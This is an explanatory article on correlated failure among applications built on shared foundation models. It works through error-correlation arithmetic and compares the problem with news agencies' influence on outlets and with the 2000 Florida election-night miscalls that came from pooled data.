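# Correlated failure when many applications rely on a few foundation models

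## What does it mean for many applications to fail together?

Correlated failure means that several systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. It has become a concern in artificial intelligence because many products can depend on the same model. Training a leading general-purpose model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, so most companies build on a model that someone else has trained. A mistake, a bias or a change in that model can then affect all the products built on it at once.

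A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" to suggest something unfinished that other things rest on, and they warned that adapted models inherit the defects of the model underneath. The foundation model is described as upstream, and the applications that use it as downstream. The company or group that trains a foundation model and offers it to others is its provider. European Union law uses "provider" more widely. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include a "downstream provider", which builds a model into an AI system whether or not it trained the model.

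### Between the model and the user

Suppose three hospitals in one city each give their doctors a digital assistant. The assistants have different names and log-in pages, and the hospitals have never discussed them with each other. But all three assistants send the doctors' questions to the same foundation model.

The doctor's question passes through several layers. Each hospital has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the question. The software also searches the hospital's policies and adds the relevant passages, called retrieved documents, to the question. One hospital may have paid for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower body of material. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that each fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. Filters may block some answers. The computers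 that run the model often belong to a cloud host, a separate company from the provider.

Hospitals already use applications built on foundation models. Banner Health, an American group with 33 acute-care hospitals, offers its 55,000 employees an assistant called BannerWise. Anthropic's *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform* describes BannerWise as combining Anthropic's model Claude, which Banner reaches through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, with document retrieval and carefully tuned prompts. OpenAI (2026) named Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI among the companies that build healthcare tools on its models, and said that Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai, among others, were adopting its own ChatGPT for Healthcare. A doctor who moved from a clinic that uses Abridge to one that uses Ambience would use a different product but still rely on OpenAI's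 models.

How far a fault spreads depends on the layer where it occurs. An out-of-date dosing table in one hospital's files misleads only that hospital's doctors. A problem at a cloud host affects every hospital that rents from it. A fault in the model can affect every hospital that uses it, but one hospital's filter may catch the bad answer, or a retrieved guideline may override it.

Some failures come from several layers acting together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical employee who tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a matching response. A passing complaint becomes a formal report, although every component did roughly its job. Neumann and Singh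 also point out that each party can usually see and control only the part it manages. For example, several organisations along the chain can each add a system prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) argues that if the model starts to show bias, an organisation cannot tell whether its own prompt, another organisation's, or the combination caused it. Three hospitals with the same problem may therefore each look for the cause in their own files.

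### An older case of the same structure

Newspapers have had a similar arrangement since the nineteenth century. Wire services, or news agencies, such as the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, sell news reports to many outlets. An editor may print a report whole, cut it, rewrite it, add a local quotation or discard it. Readers in two distant towns can therefore find the same paragraphs in different newspapers, much as doctors in two hospitals can get the same model's answer through different applications.

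The comparison with news agencies is useful mainly because researchers have studied the news for decades. They have measured how much outlets copied from the agencies, and examined whether outlets caught the agencies' errors and whether the agencies' priorities became everyone's. Researchers can ask the same questions about AI, though the evidence there is newer and less complete. The comparison is imperfect because an agency sends out one text, which an editor can read before the public does, while a model writes a new answer to each question, often with nobody checking it before the user sees it.

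Computer scientists more often take their comparison from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that, in a simple model of hiring, this can lower the quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternative. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover systems that share only major components, such as training data or an underlying model. The wider sense fits the three hospitals, whose assistants are not identical.

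In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed, and they object in particular to settling the question by a quick analogy with agriculture. Their objection would apply equally to a quick analogy with newspapers, but the news studies can still suggest what to measure.

### Stopping, being wrong, and leaning

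The simplest shared failure is an outage. If the model's servers go down, all three hospital assistants stop responding in the same minute, just as an agency's clients all lose the feed when its transmission fails. Everyone notices the outage, but they don't yet know how long it will last or whether anyone kept a substitute ready.

A shared source can also keep running but give wrong output. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) gives the example of a system that invents test results when summarising a meeting between doctor and patient. If the cause lies in the model, the same error can appear in all three hospitals, but each doctor sees one strange summary and has no reason to suspect a pattern. Likewise, a hundred newspapers can print a news agency's false report of a death, while each editor sees only their own paper's mistake.

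Applications can also share a slant. Framing is the choice of what to stress, what to leave out, and what to treat as the cause or point of a story. A news agency that covers every strike as a traffic problem passes that framing to its clients even if all its facts are right. A model's answers can be slanted in the same way, and the slant can change. Value drift is an unintended change over time in what a model favours, tolerates or refuses. After an update, the hospital assistants might recommend surgery slightly more often, even if each recommendation is defensible. Checking answers one at a time would then miss the change, so someone would have to compare large numbers of them, across months or against another source.

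Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues had more than one of these in mind when they wrote that "a bias or failure of service" in a foundation model could spread to the applications built on it, as a defective part affects the many cars or aircraft that contain it. Correlation calculations apply most directly to wrong answers, because each answer can be scored as right or wrong.

### What correlation changes, and what it leaves alone

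Suppose that each day twenty applications all receive the same new medical question, and each application gets 5% of its questions wrong. The average number of wrong answers per day is 20 × 0.05 = 1, whether or not the errors are correlated.

The spread around that average depends on how correlated the errors are. Error correlation, written r, measures how far two systems go wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they always fail together, and can be negative if one tends to be right where the other is wrong. For right-or-wrong results, r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which statisticians call phi in this setting, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) notes.

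Score an application 1 on a day when it errs and 0 otherwise. If its error rate is p, the score has variance p(1 − p), here 0.0475. To get the variance of the day's total across n applications, add up n of these variances, and then add a covariance of r × p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) carries out this sum for the average of n results; for the number of errors it comes to

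variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

With twenty applications and r = 0.3, the bracket is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the variance is 6.7 times what it would be if the applications failed independently. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day lies from the average.

| Error correlation r | Average errors per day | Standard deviation | Effective number of independent systems |
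|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 0.97 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.5 | about 3 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 1 | 4.4 | 1 |

The last column puts the same fact another way. The effective number of independent systems is how many truly independent systems would vary as much, on average, as the correlated set at hand:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less from twenty people in one household than from twenty strangers. At r = 0.3, the twenty applications behave like three independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges. Both formulas assume that every application has the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation, which no real collection will satisfy exactly.

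Suppose a doctor uses two of the applications, the second to check the first. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions. If their errors have correlation r, both are wrong on a fraction p² + r × p(1 − p) of questions, which at r = 0.3 is about 1.7%, nearly seven times as high. When the first application is wrong, the second is then also wrong about a third of the time, instead of one time in twenty. The second still catches most of the first's errors, but it is a much weaker check than its 95% accuracy would suggest.

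Correlation leaves the average error unchanged, but it makes error-free days more common and bad days worse. Suppose that on 30% of days all twenty applications pass on the model's answer, and that on the other days they err independently. This produces a correlation of exactly 0.3. No application errs on 54% of days, compared with 36% under full independence, so anyone who inspected the applications on an ordinary day would be reassured. But all twenty are wrong on 1.5% of days, or five or six times a year.

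Whether simultaneous failures are worse than the same number of errors spread over time depends on the kind of harm. If each wrong answer does the same amount of harm and the harms simply add up, twenty errors on one day are no worse than one error on each of twenty days, and correlation can be ignored. Correlation matters when the systems were supposed to back each other up, or when only so much damage can be repaired at a time.

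The correlation coefficient also doesn't determine how bad the worst day is. Consider a case where no application copies anything, but some questions are harder than others, and each application is separately more likely to fail on a hard question. If difficulty varies smoothly from day to day, so that the error rate follows a beta distribution with the same 5% average, every pair can again have a correlation of 0.3. But all twenty applications fail together on only about 0.02% of days, or once in fifteen years. The case with copying has the same r and the same standard deviation, but all twenty fail together more than eighty times as often.

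The second story could also be true of twenty applications built on twenty unrelated models, so correlated errors do not prove a shared source. Models with different brand names may not be independent either, because one provider may have trained its model on the outputs of another provider's model, a practice called distillation.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence that they fail together. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five language models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The number of yes votes had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.38 if the models had voted independently. That implies a correlation of about 0.52, which makes the five models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. But this measures correlation between votes rather than errors, and two perfect models would have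 a correlation of 1 because they would always vote alike. Researchers often report chance-corrected agreement instead, which is agreement beyond what a stated model of coincidence predicts. This still counts shared right answers as dependence if the model of coincidence doesn't account for accuracy.

Outcome homogenization occurs when the same people or cases receive the same result, often a bad one, from many separate systems. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measure it by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the doctor's two applications, the ratio is 6.7. If both error rates fall to 1% and r stays at 0.3, joint failures drop from 1.7% of cases to 0.3%, but the ratio rises to 31. Better models therefore make joint failures rarer, but assuming independence underestimates them by a larger factor.

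The same paper observes that hiring managers at different companies often rejected the same applicants long before they had software to do it, because the companies wanted similar people or the managers shared prejudices. A fair test of a shared model's effect therefore needs a second comparison, with systems that do the same job without sharing a model.

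## How much news came from wire services, and how was that measured?

Estimates of the share of articles that come from news agencies range from about a tenth to three-quarters, partly because outlets differ and partly because researchers used different definitions of agency copy.

The easiest method is to count credit lines, but this misses many agency stories because newspapers often don't name the agency whose report they print. Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, studied 2,207 domestic news stories that five British national newspapers ran over two weeks in 2006. The papers credited only 1% of the stories to the Press Association, Britain's main domestic agency, or any other agency. But when the researchers compared the stories with agency copy by hand, 30% repeated it almost word for word and another 19% depended on it heavily. (Their table pools agencies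 with other media, so the agencies' own share may be somewhat lower.) One front-page story in the *Daily Telegraph*, about problems at the Wembley stadium site, carried a staff reporter's name, but most of its key facts and quotations had appeared in Press Association copy the day before.

Comparing stories by hand is slow, and two weeks of five newspapers is a small sample. Later researchers have mostly used software instead.

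### Three ways to compare texts by computer

One approach looks for identical runs of words. Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, cut each article into overlapping runs of seven words, so a ten-word sentence gave four runs (words 1 to 7, 2 to 8, 3 to 9 and 4 to 10). An index recorded which articles contained each run. A run in a newspaper article counted as agency text if it also appeared in agency copy.

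This method can find a single copied sentence inside an otherwise original article, but it can miss text that has been lightly edited. In Nicholls's example, the *Mirror* and the *Telegraph* printed slightly different versions of the same quotation. Both contain the six words "get out and about and meet", but the words on either side differ, so a search for seven-word runs misses the match. A search for five-word runs would catch it, but would also pick up more stock phrases that nobody copied. Some matches are noise, such as the most common runs in Nicholls's collection, which came from the Associated Press's copyright notice and each appeared in more than 17,000 articles. Nicholls therefore suggests ignoring any seven-word run that appears fifty times or more, and any article in which no more than 5% of the runs match.

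Cosine similarity drops word order altogether. The software turns each article into a list of word counts and gives rare words more weight, since two articles that both name a small village are more likely to concern the same event than two that both mention the government. It then treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching counts) / (length of the first list × length of the second list)

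Here the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Suppose an agency item contains "flood" twice, "Zwolle" once and "dyke" once, and a newspaper article contains "flood", "Zwolle" and "minister" once each. Without the extra weight for rare words, their similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√6 × √3), or about 0.71. The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions, in any order.

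*A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* (Welbers, Van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2018) scored the similarity of newspaper and agency articles by comparing only the nouns and names in each article's headline and first five sentences. To check these scores against human judgement, a coder who could not see them read 450 pairs of articles. A similarity of 0.4 was the best cut-off for deciding that two articles covered the same event, and 0.7 was the best for deciding that one was a full or partial copy of the other. Each cut-off was rated by combining the share of pairs above it that really matched with the share of real matches that lay above it. The combined score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for events and 0.87 for copies.

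Cosine similarity still can't show how much a journalist rewrote. Edit distance can, because it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*, built a measure on it that they call the churnalism index, after a word for journalism that recycles press releases and agency copy. They reasoned that merely shortening an agency report adds nothing to it, so the index ignores the cuts:

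churnalism index = 1 − [edit distance − (source length − article length)] / article length

If an agency item has length 100, a newspaper article has length 60, and the edit distance between them is 46, shortening the item accounts for 100 − 60 = 40 of the edits. The other 6 edits change the wording. The index is one minus those edits divided by the article's length, or 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. In a manual check, pairs that scored above 0.7 were nearly identical.

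The formula is less accurate when a journalist adds material. If a newspaper prints all of a 60-word agency item and adds 40 words of its own, the edit distance is 40, the length difference is −40, and the index falls to 0.2, although three-fifths of the article is agency text. Long articles can therefore look more original than they are. This can distort comparisons between print and online news, because print articles are usually longer.

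### The Dutch year

Boumans and colleagues applied both cosine similarity and the churnalism index to Dutch news from all of 2014. They collected 119,452 items from the national agency, Algemeen Nederlands Persbureau (ANP), and 247,161 articles from the print and online editions of three national newspapers and from Nu.nl, a popular news site with no print edition. They called an article agency-based if its similarity to an ANP item from the same day or the two days before was at least 0.65.

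On average, 68% of online articles and 23% of print articles passed that test. At Nu.nl, 75% did. The print share varied widely, from 48% at the free newspaper *Metro* to 16% at *de Volkskrant* and 12% at *De Telegraaf*, which are both paid newspapers. Agency-based articles also stayed closer to the agency's text online, with a mean churnalism index of 0.87, compared with 0.74 in print. An index of 0.87 typically means that an editor shortened the text and changed a word or two.

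Nu.nl is an exception because it drew more of its articles from ANP than any other title but rewrote them more than most, with an index of 0.72. How much an outlet takes from a wire service therefore doesn't determine how much it rewrites, and an outlet can rewrite every sentence without doing any reporting of its own.

The online figures may be a little high, because Boumans and colleagues collected only the free articles from *de Volkskrant* and *De Telegraaf*, and paywalled articles are probably more often original. However, the cut-off of 0.65 lowers the figures by leaving out every article that used the agency only in part.

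The Welbers study also examined ANP, but only for political news in five newspapers. In print, about 31% of articles concerned an event that ANP had already covered, but only about 9% were likely copies or rewrites. Online, in the first half of 2013, between half and three-quarters of the political articles at the four newspapers that subscribed to ANP were full or partial copies. The median delay between the agency's item and the newspaper's article was 12 minutes for copies and 14 minutes for articles on the same event.

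### Other countries, and newer studies

*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2020) tracked what French news media published online in 2013 and found that other outlets reproduced a quarter of news stories in under four minutes. The published abstract describes the copying as "substantial" but gives no figure. The April 2019 working paper reports that only 32.6% of the text in articles was original and the rest repeated earlier text word for word. This figure covers only the third of articles that the software could group into shared news events. Many of the others were local stories that no other outlet covered, so the original share of all French online news was probably higher.

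After Cagé and colleagues excluded agency copy, articles still took an average of 16% of their text from competing outlets. A story can therefore reach readers through a second newspaper that never subscribed to its original source.

Nicholls found much less copying. In more than 160,000 articles that leading American and British news sites published over a month in 2017, 27.3% of the text came from four major agencies and 70.1% was original. Direct copying between competitors was rare, at about 1%. Much of the agency text appeared in a few outlets, such as *Mail Online* and the *Washington Post*, which publish large numbers of agency reports unchanged.

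More recent work suggests that news outlets still depend on wire services. Šķestere (2025), in *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat*, studied how Latvian news sites covered a local government reform in 2019 and 2020. Latvia has one national agency, LETA. Of 1,318 articles, 47% followed a LETA item closely enough to count as agency-based, and 37% were near-verbatim copies. Coverage of one contested reform may not be typical of Latvian news, but original reporting on it would have been valuable.

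News agencies also take material from other agencies. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) examines how the Slovenian Press Agency, which has few correspondents abroad, wrote its English-language articles from the reports of 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. Comparing runs of words or word counts doesn't work across languages, so the study used a language model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. The results table shows matches in 387 of 1,037 Slovenian articles, or 37%, although the abstract gives 52%. Only 4.4% of the matches were between two single sentences. The journalists had usually merged, split or paraphrased what they took, so a search for identical wording would have missed most of it. However, in a test on other texts, the method could not tell real paraphrases from sentences that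 merely resembled each other, so some of the matches may be two agencies independently describing the same event.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | News examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Domestic news in five British papers, 2006 | Stories wholly or mainly from agencies or other media, judged by hand | 49% of stories |
| Welbers and colleagues | Political news in Dutch papers | Similarity of 0.7 or more | About 9% of print articles; 50–75% online at subscribing papers |
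| Boumans and colleagues | General news in four Dutch titles, 2014 | Similarity of 0.65 or more | 23% of print articles; 68% online |
| Cagé and colleagues | French online articles on shared events, 2013 | Any text identical to an earlier article's | 67% of text |
| Nicholls | American and British news sites, 2017 | Seven-word runs from four agencies | 27% of text |
| Šķestere | One reform on Latvian news sites, 2019–20 | Similarity of 0.5 or more | 47% of articles |

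These numbers should not be averaged, or compared to show that one country's press does less of its own reporting than another's, because some are shares of articles and others are shares of text. An article that takes two-thirds of its words from an agency counts as a whole agency-based article in the Dutch studies, but as two-thirds of an article in the French and Anglo-American ones.

The cut-off matters just as much. Welbers and colleagues got 31% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 9% with a cut-off of 0.7, using the same Dutch print articles. The lower cut-off comes closer to measuring how often the agency might have drawn a newspaper's attention to an event, and the higher one to measuring how often the newspaper used the agency's words.

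The samples also differ. Every newspaper has its own reporters covering national politics, so one would expect less copying there than in general news. The French study looked only at stories that many outlets covered, which pushes its estimate up.

The hardest problem is that two articles can match without either having copied the other. If a ministry sends out a press release and both the agency and a newspaper use it, the texts will be alike. Boumans and colleagues counted only agency items that appeared before the newspaper's article, which helps, but a fast agency will usually come first even when it had no influence. The newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*, for example, gave up its ANP subscription in 2010, yet in 2013 many of the events in its political coverage had appeared on ANP first. Its journalists may have followed the agency through competitors' websites or independently reported the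 same political news a few hours later.

It is unclear how much press releases distort the numbers. Boumans and colleagues think the effect is small in the Netherlands, citing an earlier study of the same newspapers in which only 3 of 19,985 articles about organisations replicated those organisations' press releases. Nicholls traced 0.05% of text to press releases, but searched only one distributor's archive, and public relations firms increasingly email their material straight to journalists. In Britain, Lewis and colleagues found that 19% of newspaper stories came mainly or wholly from public relations material. They add that much of this material arrives through agency copy, which journalists tend to trust. If an agency story is based on a ministry's press release, a newspaper that used the ministry's press office instead of the agency would still have the same source.

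The same ambiguity arose with the twenty medical applications, which could fail together because they shared a model or because some questions were hard for all of them. Matching text is better evidence of a shared source than matching errors, since two journalists rarely write the same long sentence by accident. But matching text does not prove that the article would have been different, or missing, without the agency.

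### Who said where the story came from

Outlets varied widely in how often they credited ANP. *De Telegraaf* never did, in print or online, in a year when it published more articles than any other newspaper in the Boumans study. *Metro* and Nu.nl credited ANP in well over 90% of their agency-based articles. *De Volkskrant* credited it in 95% of such articles online and 70% in print. Nicholls found that American and British sites credited most of the agency text they used heavily.

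The British figure of 1% is therefore not a general rule. Readers of Nu.nl could learn from the credit lines where most of its news came from, but readers of *De Telegraaf* could not, much like a doctor whose AI assistant shows the hospital's name but not the model's. Someone who checked *De Telegraaf* against *Metro* could not tell from *De Telegraaf* when both had printed the same report.

Outlets were also less open about copying competitors than about copying agencies. In the French study, once agency copy was set aside, only 3.4% of articles named the rival outlet they had copied. A newspaper loses little by crediting an agency, which sells its text for reuse, but naming a competitor sends readers there.

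Boumans and colleagues describe an American comparison of the LexisNexis news archive with Google News. Because of licensing agreements, LexisNexis listed an agency story only once, no matter how many newspapers had run it, and it lacked half or more of the stories that appeared in major newspapers. Anyone who used the archive to study the American press would have overestimated how much of its reporting was independent.

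### Money and time

Outlets with the least time and resources generally relied most on agencies. Websites relied on them more than printed papers did, and the free *Metro* relied on them more than paid papers did. In France, the slowest 5% of articles to appear on a story had nearly twice as large a share of original content as the fastest 5%. In Latvia, the public broadcaster's site copied least. Its editor-in-chief told Šķestere that "the stronger the editorial team, the less need there is" for agency copy, while the editor of a commercial site said that commercial media would find it very hard to work without an agency.

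Lewis, Williams and colleagues estimated in *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism* that journalists at Britain's national newspapers were producing three times as much copy as twenty years earlier, although their number had hardly changed. Reporters at the Press Association, the news agency, also complained of writing up to ten stories a day.

Cost pressure does not fully explain how much newspapers rely on wire services. Dutch newspapers cut hundreds of jobs between 2008 and 2011, but Welbers and colleagues found that their print editions did not use the news agency ANP more between 2008 and 2013, and in some cases used it less. ANP was also cutting staff in those years, and newspapers could find more and more free material online. When a shared source gets worse or loses its exclusivity, some clients will look elsewhere even if they are short of money.

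### Same agency, different newspapers

Even if most outlets rely on one agency, whether they all carry the same news depends on what each editor picks.

Suppose an agency sends out 100 items a day, and two newspapers print nothing else, each choosing its items independently and at random. If each prints 20 items, they will have about four in common (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), or a fifth of each paper. If each prints 80, they will share about 64, or four-fifths. Both papers depend entirely on the agency in either case, but they overlap more in the second because each prints more of what the agency sends.

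Real editors don't choose at random, and they may agree on which stories are important. Welbers and colleagues found that ANP contributed to a substantial share of each printed newspaper's political news, but that the papers mostly used different ANP items. For most pairs of papers, less than 30% of one paper's agency-linked articles on politics traced back to ANP items that the other had also used. The highest figure was 42%.

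The overlap was much larger online, exceeding 90% for three newspapers, *Algemeen Dagblad*, *de Volkskrant* and *Trouw*. Those three had the same owner, which in 2011 had set up a central editorial board to manage general news for their websites, so the agency alone can't explain their near-identical choices.

The AI equivalent of an editor's selection is partly the task an application uses its model for. Two products built on one model may seldom meet the same fault if one drafts contracts and the other marks homework, while three hospital assistants that answer the same kinds of question are closer to the Dutch websites. But selection only reduces how often outlets rely on the same item. When several newspapers pick the same incorrect agency report, they all start with the same mistake, and each has to notice it separately.

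## When the shared news source was wrong, did the outlets catch it?

Outlets have caught a shared source's mistakes mainly when someone had other information to check the source against and a reason to check. The best-documented case is the American presidential election of 7 November 2000. Five television networks relied on one pool of data and twice declared a winner in Florida too early, each time for a different candidate.

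### One pool, four decision desks

American networks use statistical projections to announce, or "call", the winner of a state long before officials finish counting. In the 1980s each network ran its own exit polls, which ask people leaving polling places how they voted. The networks merged those polls in 1990 to save money, and in 1993 they combined them with an older shared vote count to form Voter News Service (VNS). ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News, NBC and the Associated Press (AP) owned VNS in 2000, according to *An evaluation of procedures and operations used by the Voter News Service* (Biemer, Folsom and colleagues, 2003).

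The networks had intended VNS to call races for all of them. But in 1994 ABC got ahead of its competitors by making its own projections from the pooled data, and the others soon did the same. By 2000 the five networks had four decision desks, with CBS and CNN sharing one. Each desk was a team of analysts who read the same VNS data and recommended when to call a state.

In Florida, VNS polled voters at 45 precincts. It also collected early results from a sample of 120 of the state's 5,885 precincts, and running totals from all 67 counties. A computer model combined these with past voting patterns to estimate the result.

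### The call for Gore

At 7:50 p.m. the model put the Democrat, Al Gore, 5.4 percentage points ahead of the Republican, George W. Bush, with a better than 99.5% chance of winning the state. Some polling places in western Florida were still open. Shepard (2001), in *How They Blew It*, reconstructed when each organisation made its calls (Eastern time):

| Organisation | Called Florida for Gore | Called Florida for Bush |
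|---|---|---|
| NBC | 7:49 p.m. | 2:17 a.m. |
| CBS | 7:50 p.m. | 2:17 a.m. |
| VNS | 7:50 p.m. | No call |
| Fox News | 7:52 p.m. | 2:16 a.m. |
| AP | 7:53 p.m. | No call |
| CNN | 7:55 p.m. | 2:18 a.m. |
| ABC | 8:02 p.m. | 2:20 a.m. |

ABC was the last to make the call because three of its advisers thought it premature. One of them, the political scientist Christopher Achen, had spent four days studying why VNS's model picked the wrong winner in a 1996 Senate race. Achen put Gore's chance of winning Florida at about 85%. ABC made the call anyway once its competitors had.

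Several of VNS's inputs were wrong. *The Case for Caution* (Konner, 2003), which draws on a review that Konner and two other journalists wrote for CNN, reports that the Tampa exit poll was off by 16% in Gore's favour, and that the actual Tampa vote, which would have shown the error, was not yet in. VNS had also expected absentee ballots, which exit polls miss, to make up 7.5% of the Florida vote, but they made up 12%. They were 23.7% more Republican than the election-day vote, while VNS had assumed 15.3%.

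Shepard disputes that the exit polls were to blame, and reports that VNS's editorial director, Murray Edelman, told members in a confidential memo that absentee votes were the biggest problem. But absentee votes can't explain the whole error. On Konner's figures, they would have shifted the margin by about 1.7 points, or 3.4 if her percentages describe the Republican share of the vote instead of the gap between the parties, and the model was wrong by more than five points. Whichever input caused most of the error, all the desks received it from VNS.

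The outlets did catch a later mistake. At 9:07 p.m., VNS's total for Gore in Duval County appeared as 43,023 instead of 4,302 because someone typed an extra digit. An ABC adviser noticed that the county's new results helped the Republican candidate for the Senate but the Democrat for president, which made no sense. The CBS and CNN analysts saw that Gore apparently had 98% of the county's vote and phoned VNS. After VNS removed the bad figure, the race looked tied. CBS withdrew its call at 9:54 p.m., and VNS withdrew its own at 10:16 p.m.

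The Duval figure was so absurd that analysts could spot the error without a second source. The estimate behind the Gore call looked plausible until about two hours of real vote counts undermined it.

### The call for Bush

By 2 a.m. it was clear that whoever won Florida would become president. In Volusia County, a faulty memory card recorded minus 16,022 votes for Gore and 2,813 for Bush in a precinct with 585 registered voters. The real vote was 193 for Gore and 22 for Bush, as Meyer reports in *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call*. County officials had traced the error to that precinct by 1:24 a.m., but the false total still entered VNS's system at 2:08. Within minutes, Bush's statewide lead on VNS's screens jumped from about 29,000 votes to 51,000.

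VNS also estimated that about 180,000 votes remained to be counted, when the true number was about twice that. Together, the two errors overstated the share of the remaining votes that Gore needed to catch up. By VNS's figures, he was 50,000 votes behind and needed 64% of the remaining votes, assuming they all went to him or Bush. Bush's real lead was closer to 30,000, so Gore would have needed 58% of 180,000 votes. With that lead and 360,000 votes left, he needed only 54%, and many of those votes were in heavily Democratic areas.

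Fox News called Florida, and with it the presidency, for Bush at 2:16 a.m., and the other four networks followed within four minutes. Gore conceded, then took the concession back as Bush's lead shrank to about 2,000 votes. NBC withdrew its call at 4 a.m. The race had been too close for anyone to know the winner when the networks called it, though Bush eventually won the state after the Supreme Court ended weeks of dispute.

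AP didn't make the call. Its president, Louis Boccardi, explained why when he testified at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001). AP ran its own count, with about 5,000 people at county election offices across the country, and its Florida totals were more up to date than VNS's. By Shepard's account, Bush's lead in AP's count fell from about 56,500 at 1:47 a.m. to 30,500 at 2:16. AP's reporters also knew that many uncounted votes were in Broward and Palm Beach, two large Democratic counties.

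This second count was not fully independent, because AP and VNS both got their figures from county officials. The Volusia error entered both counts, and neither organization had corrected it when the networks made their calls. It distorted AP's total less because AP had newer results from other counties.

The networks could have consulted AP's numbers. AP sold an election-night service that updated vote totals up to twelve times an hour, but no network subscribed. At 3 a.m. the CBS and CNN analysts were looking up AP's totals on Yahoo. *The American Prospect* cites critics who thought that relying on one source when a second was available broke a cardinal rule of journalism.

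### Bad data, haste or imitation?

AP had better numbers, but VNS had the same faulty numbers as the networks and still did not call Florida for Bush. Konner attributes this to its staff's awareness of the errors earlier that night. When the head of NBC's decision desk asked Edelman for a reason not to call the state, Edelman had none, and NBC made the call. At ABC, Achen again advised waiting because he couldn't tell whether the total included absentee votes and he expected mistakes at the end of a long night.

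Konner's panel blamed the pressure to be first, among other causes. It is harder to tell whether the networks also copied each other. FAIR, a media watchdog, thought the timing suggested a rush to follow Fox. But Bush's lead had just jumped on every desk's screens at once, and desks watching the same data can reach the same conclusion within minutes without copying. Warren Mitofsky, who ran the CBS and CNN desk, told Meyer, "I would have made that call without hearing anybody else's call." He also said he would never have made it if he had known how many votes were left.

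The Gore call is better evidence of imitation, because ABC followed its competitors against its own experts' advice. ABC later announced that it would ban televisions from its decision desk rooms.

Outlets with separate data would still have faced this pressure. AP had its own count, but newspapers on deadline kept phoning to ask why it hadn't declared a winner, and its executive editor remembered feeling "extremely lonely". So outlets can fail together because they share a source, because they watch each other, or both. A second source helps only if someone is willing to disagree with the other outlets based on what it shows.

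### Why agreement looked like confirmation

On election night in 2000, the networks all named the same winner. *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center study of how the broadcasts described their calls, found that the networks largely failed to acknowledge their shared reliance on VNS, which created the impression that five separate research efforts had reached identical results.

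The networks' agreement is much stronger evidence if they made their calls independently. VNS designed its models to accept a 1-in-200 risk of a wrong call. If five networks each ran that risk independently, all five would be wrong about the same state once in 320 billion times. If all five repeated VNS's call, they would all be wrong once in 200 times, and the other four announcements would add no evidence to the first. The desks used some judgement of their own, so the real situation lay between these two cases. In a close race, the risk of each call was also well above 1 in 200, because VNS's figure mostly left out errors other than sampling error.

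Telling viewers about VNS might have helped less than hoped. *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019) reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a consensus based on a single primary source as in one based on independent sources. The doctor who checks one AI assistant against another could be misled in the same way.

Philip Meyer, the journalism professor who later wrote about the Volusia error, had warned against the pool in 1991. In 1988, the networks still ran separate polls, which sometimes embarrassed them by giving different results. Shepard quotes Meyer as saying that this visible conflict was good because it reminded everybody "how delicate these instruments are". Pooling the data spared the networks the embarrassment, but it also removed the reminder.

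### The pool's successors

*The Washington Times* (2003) reported that the owners of VNS disbanded it in January 2003. A new consortium, the National Election Pool, hired Edison Research to supply its data. AP and Fox News left the consortium in 2017, and for several years the networks used two rival sets of numbers.

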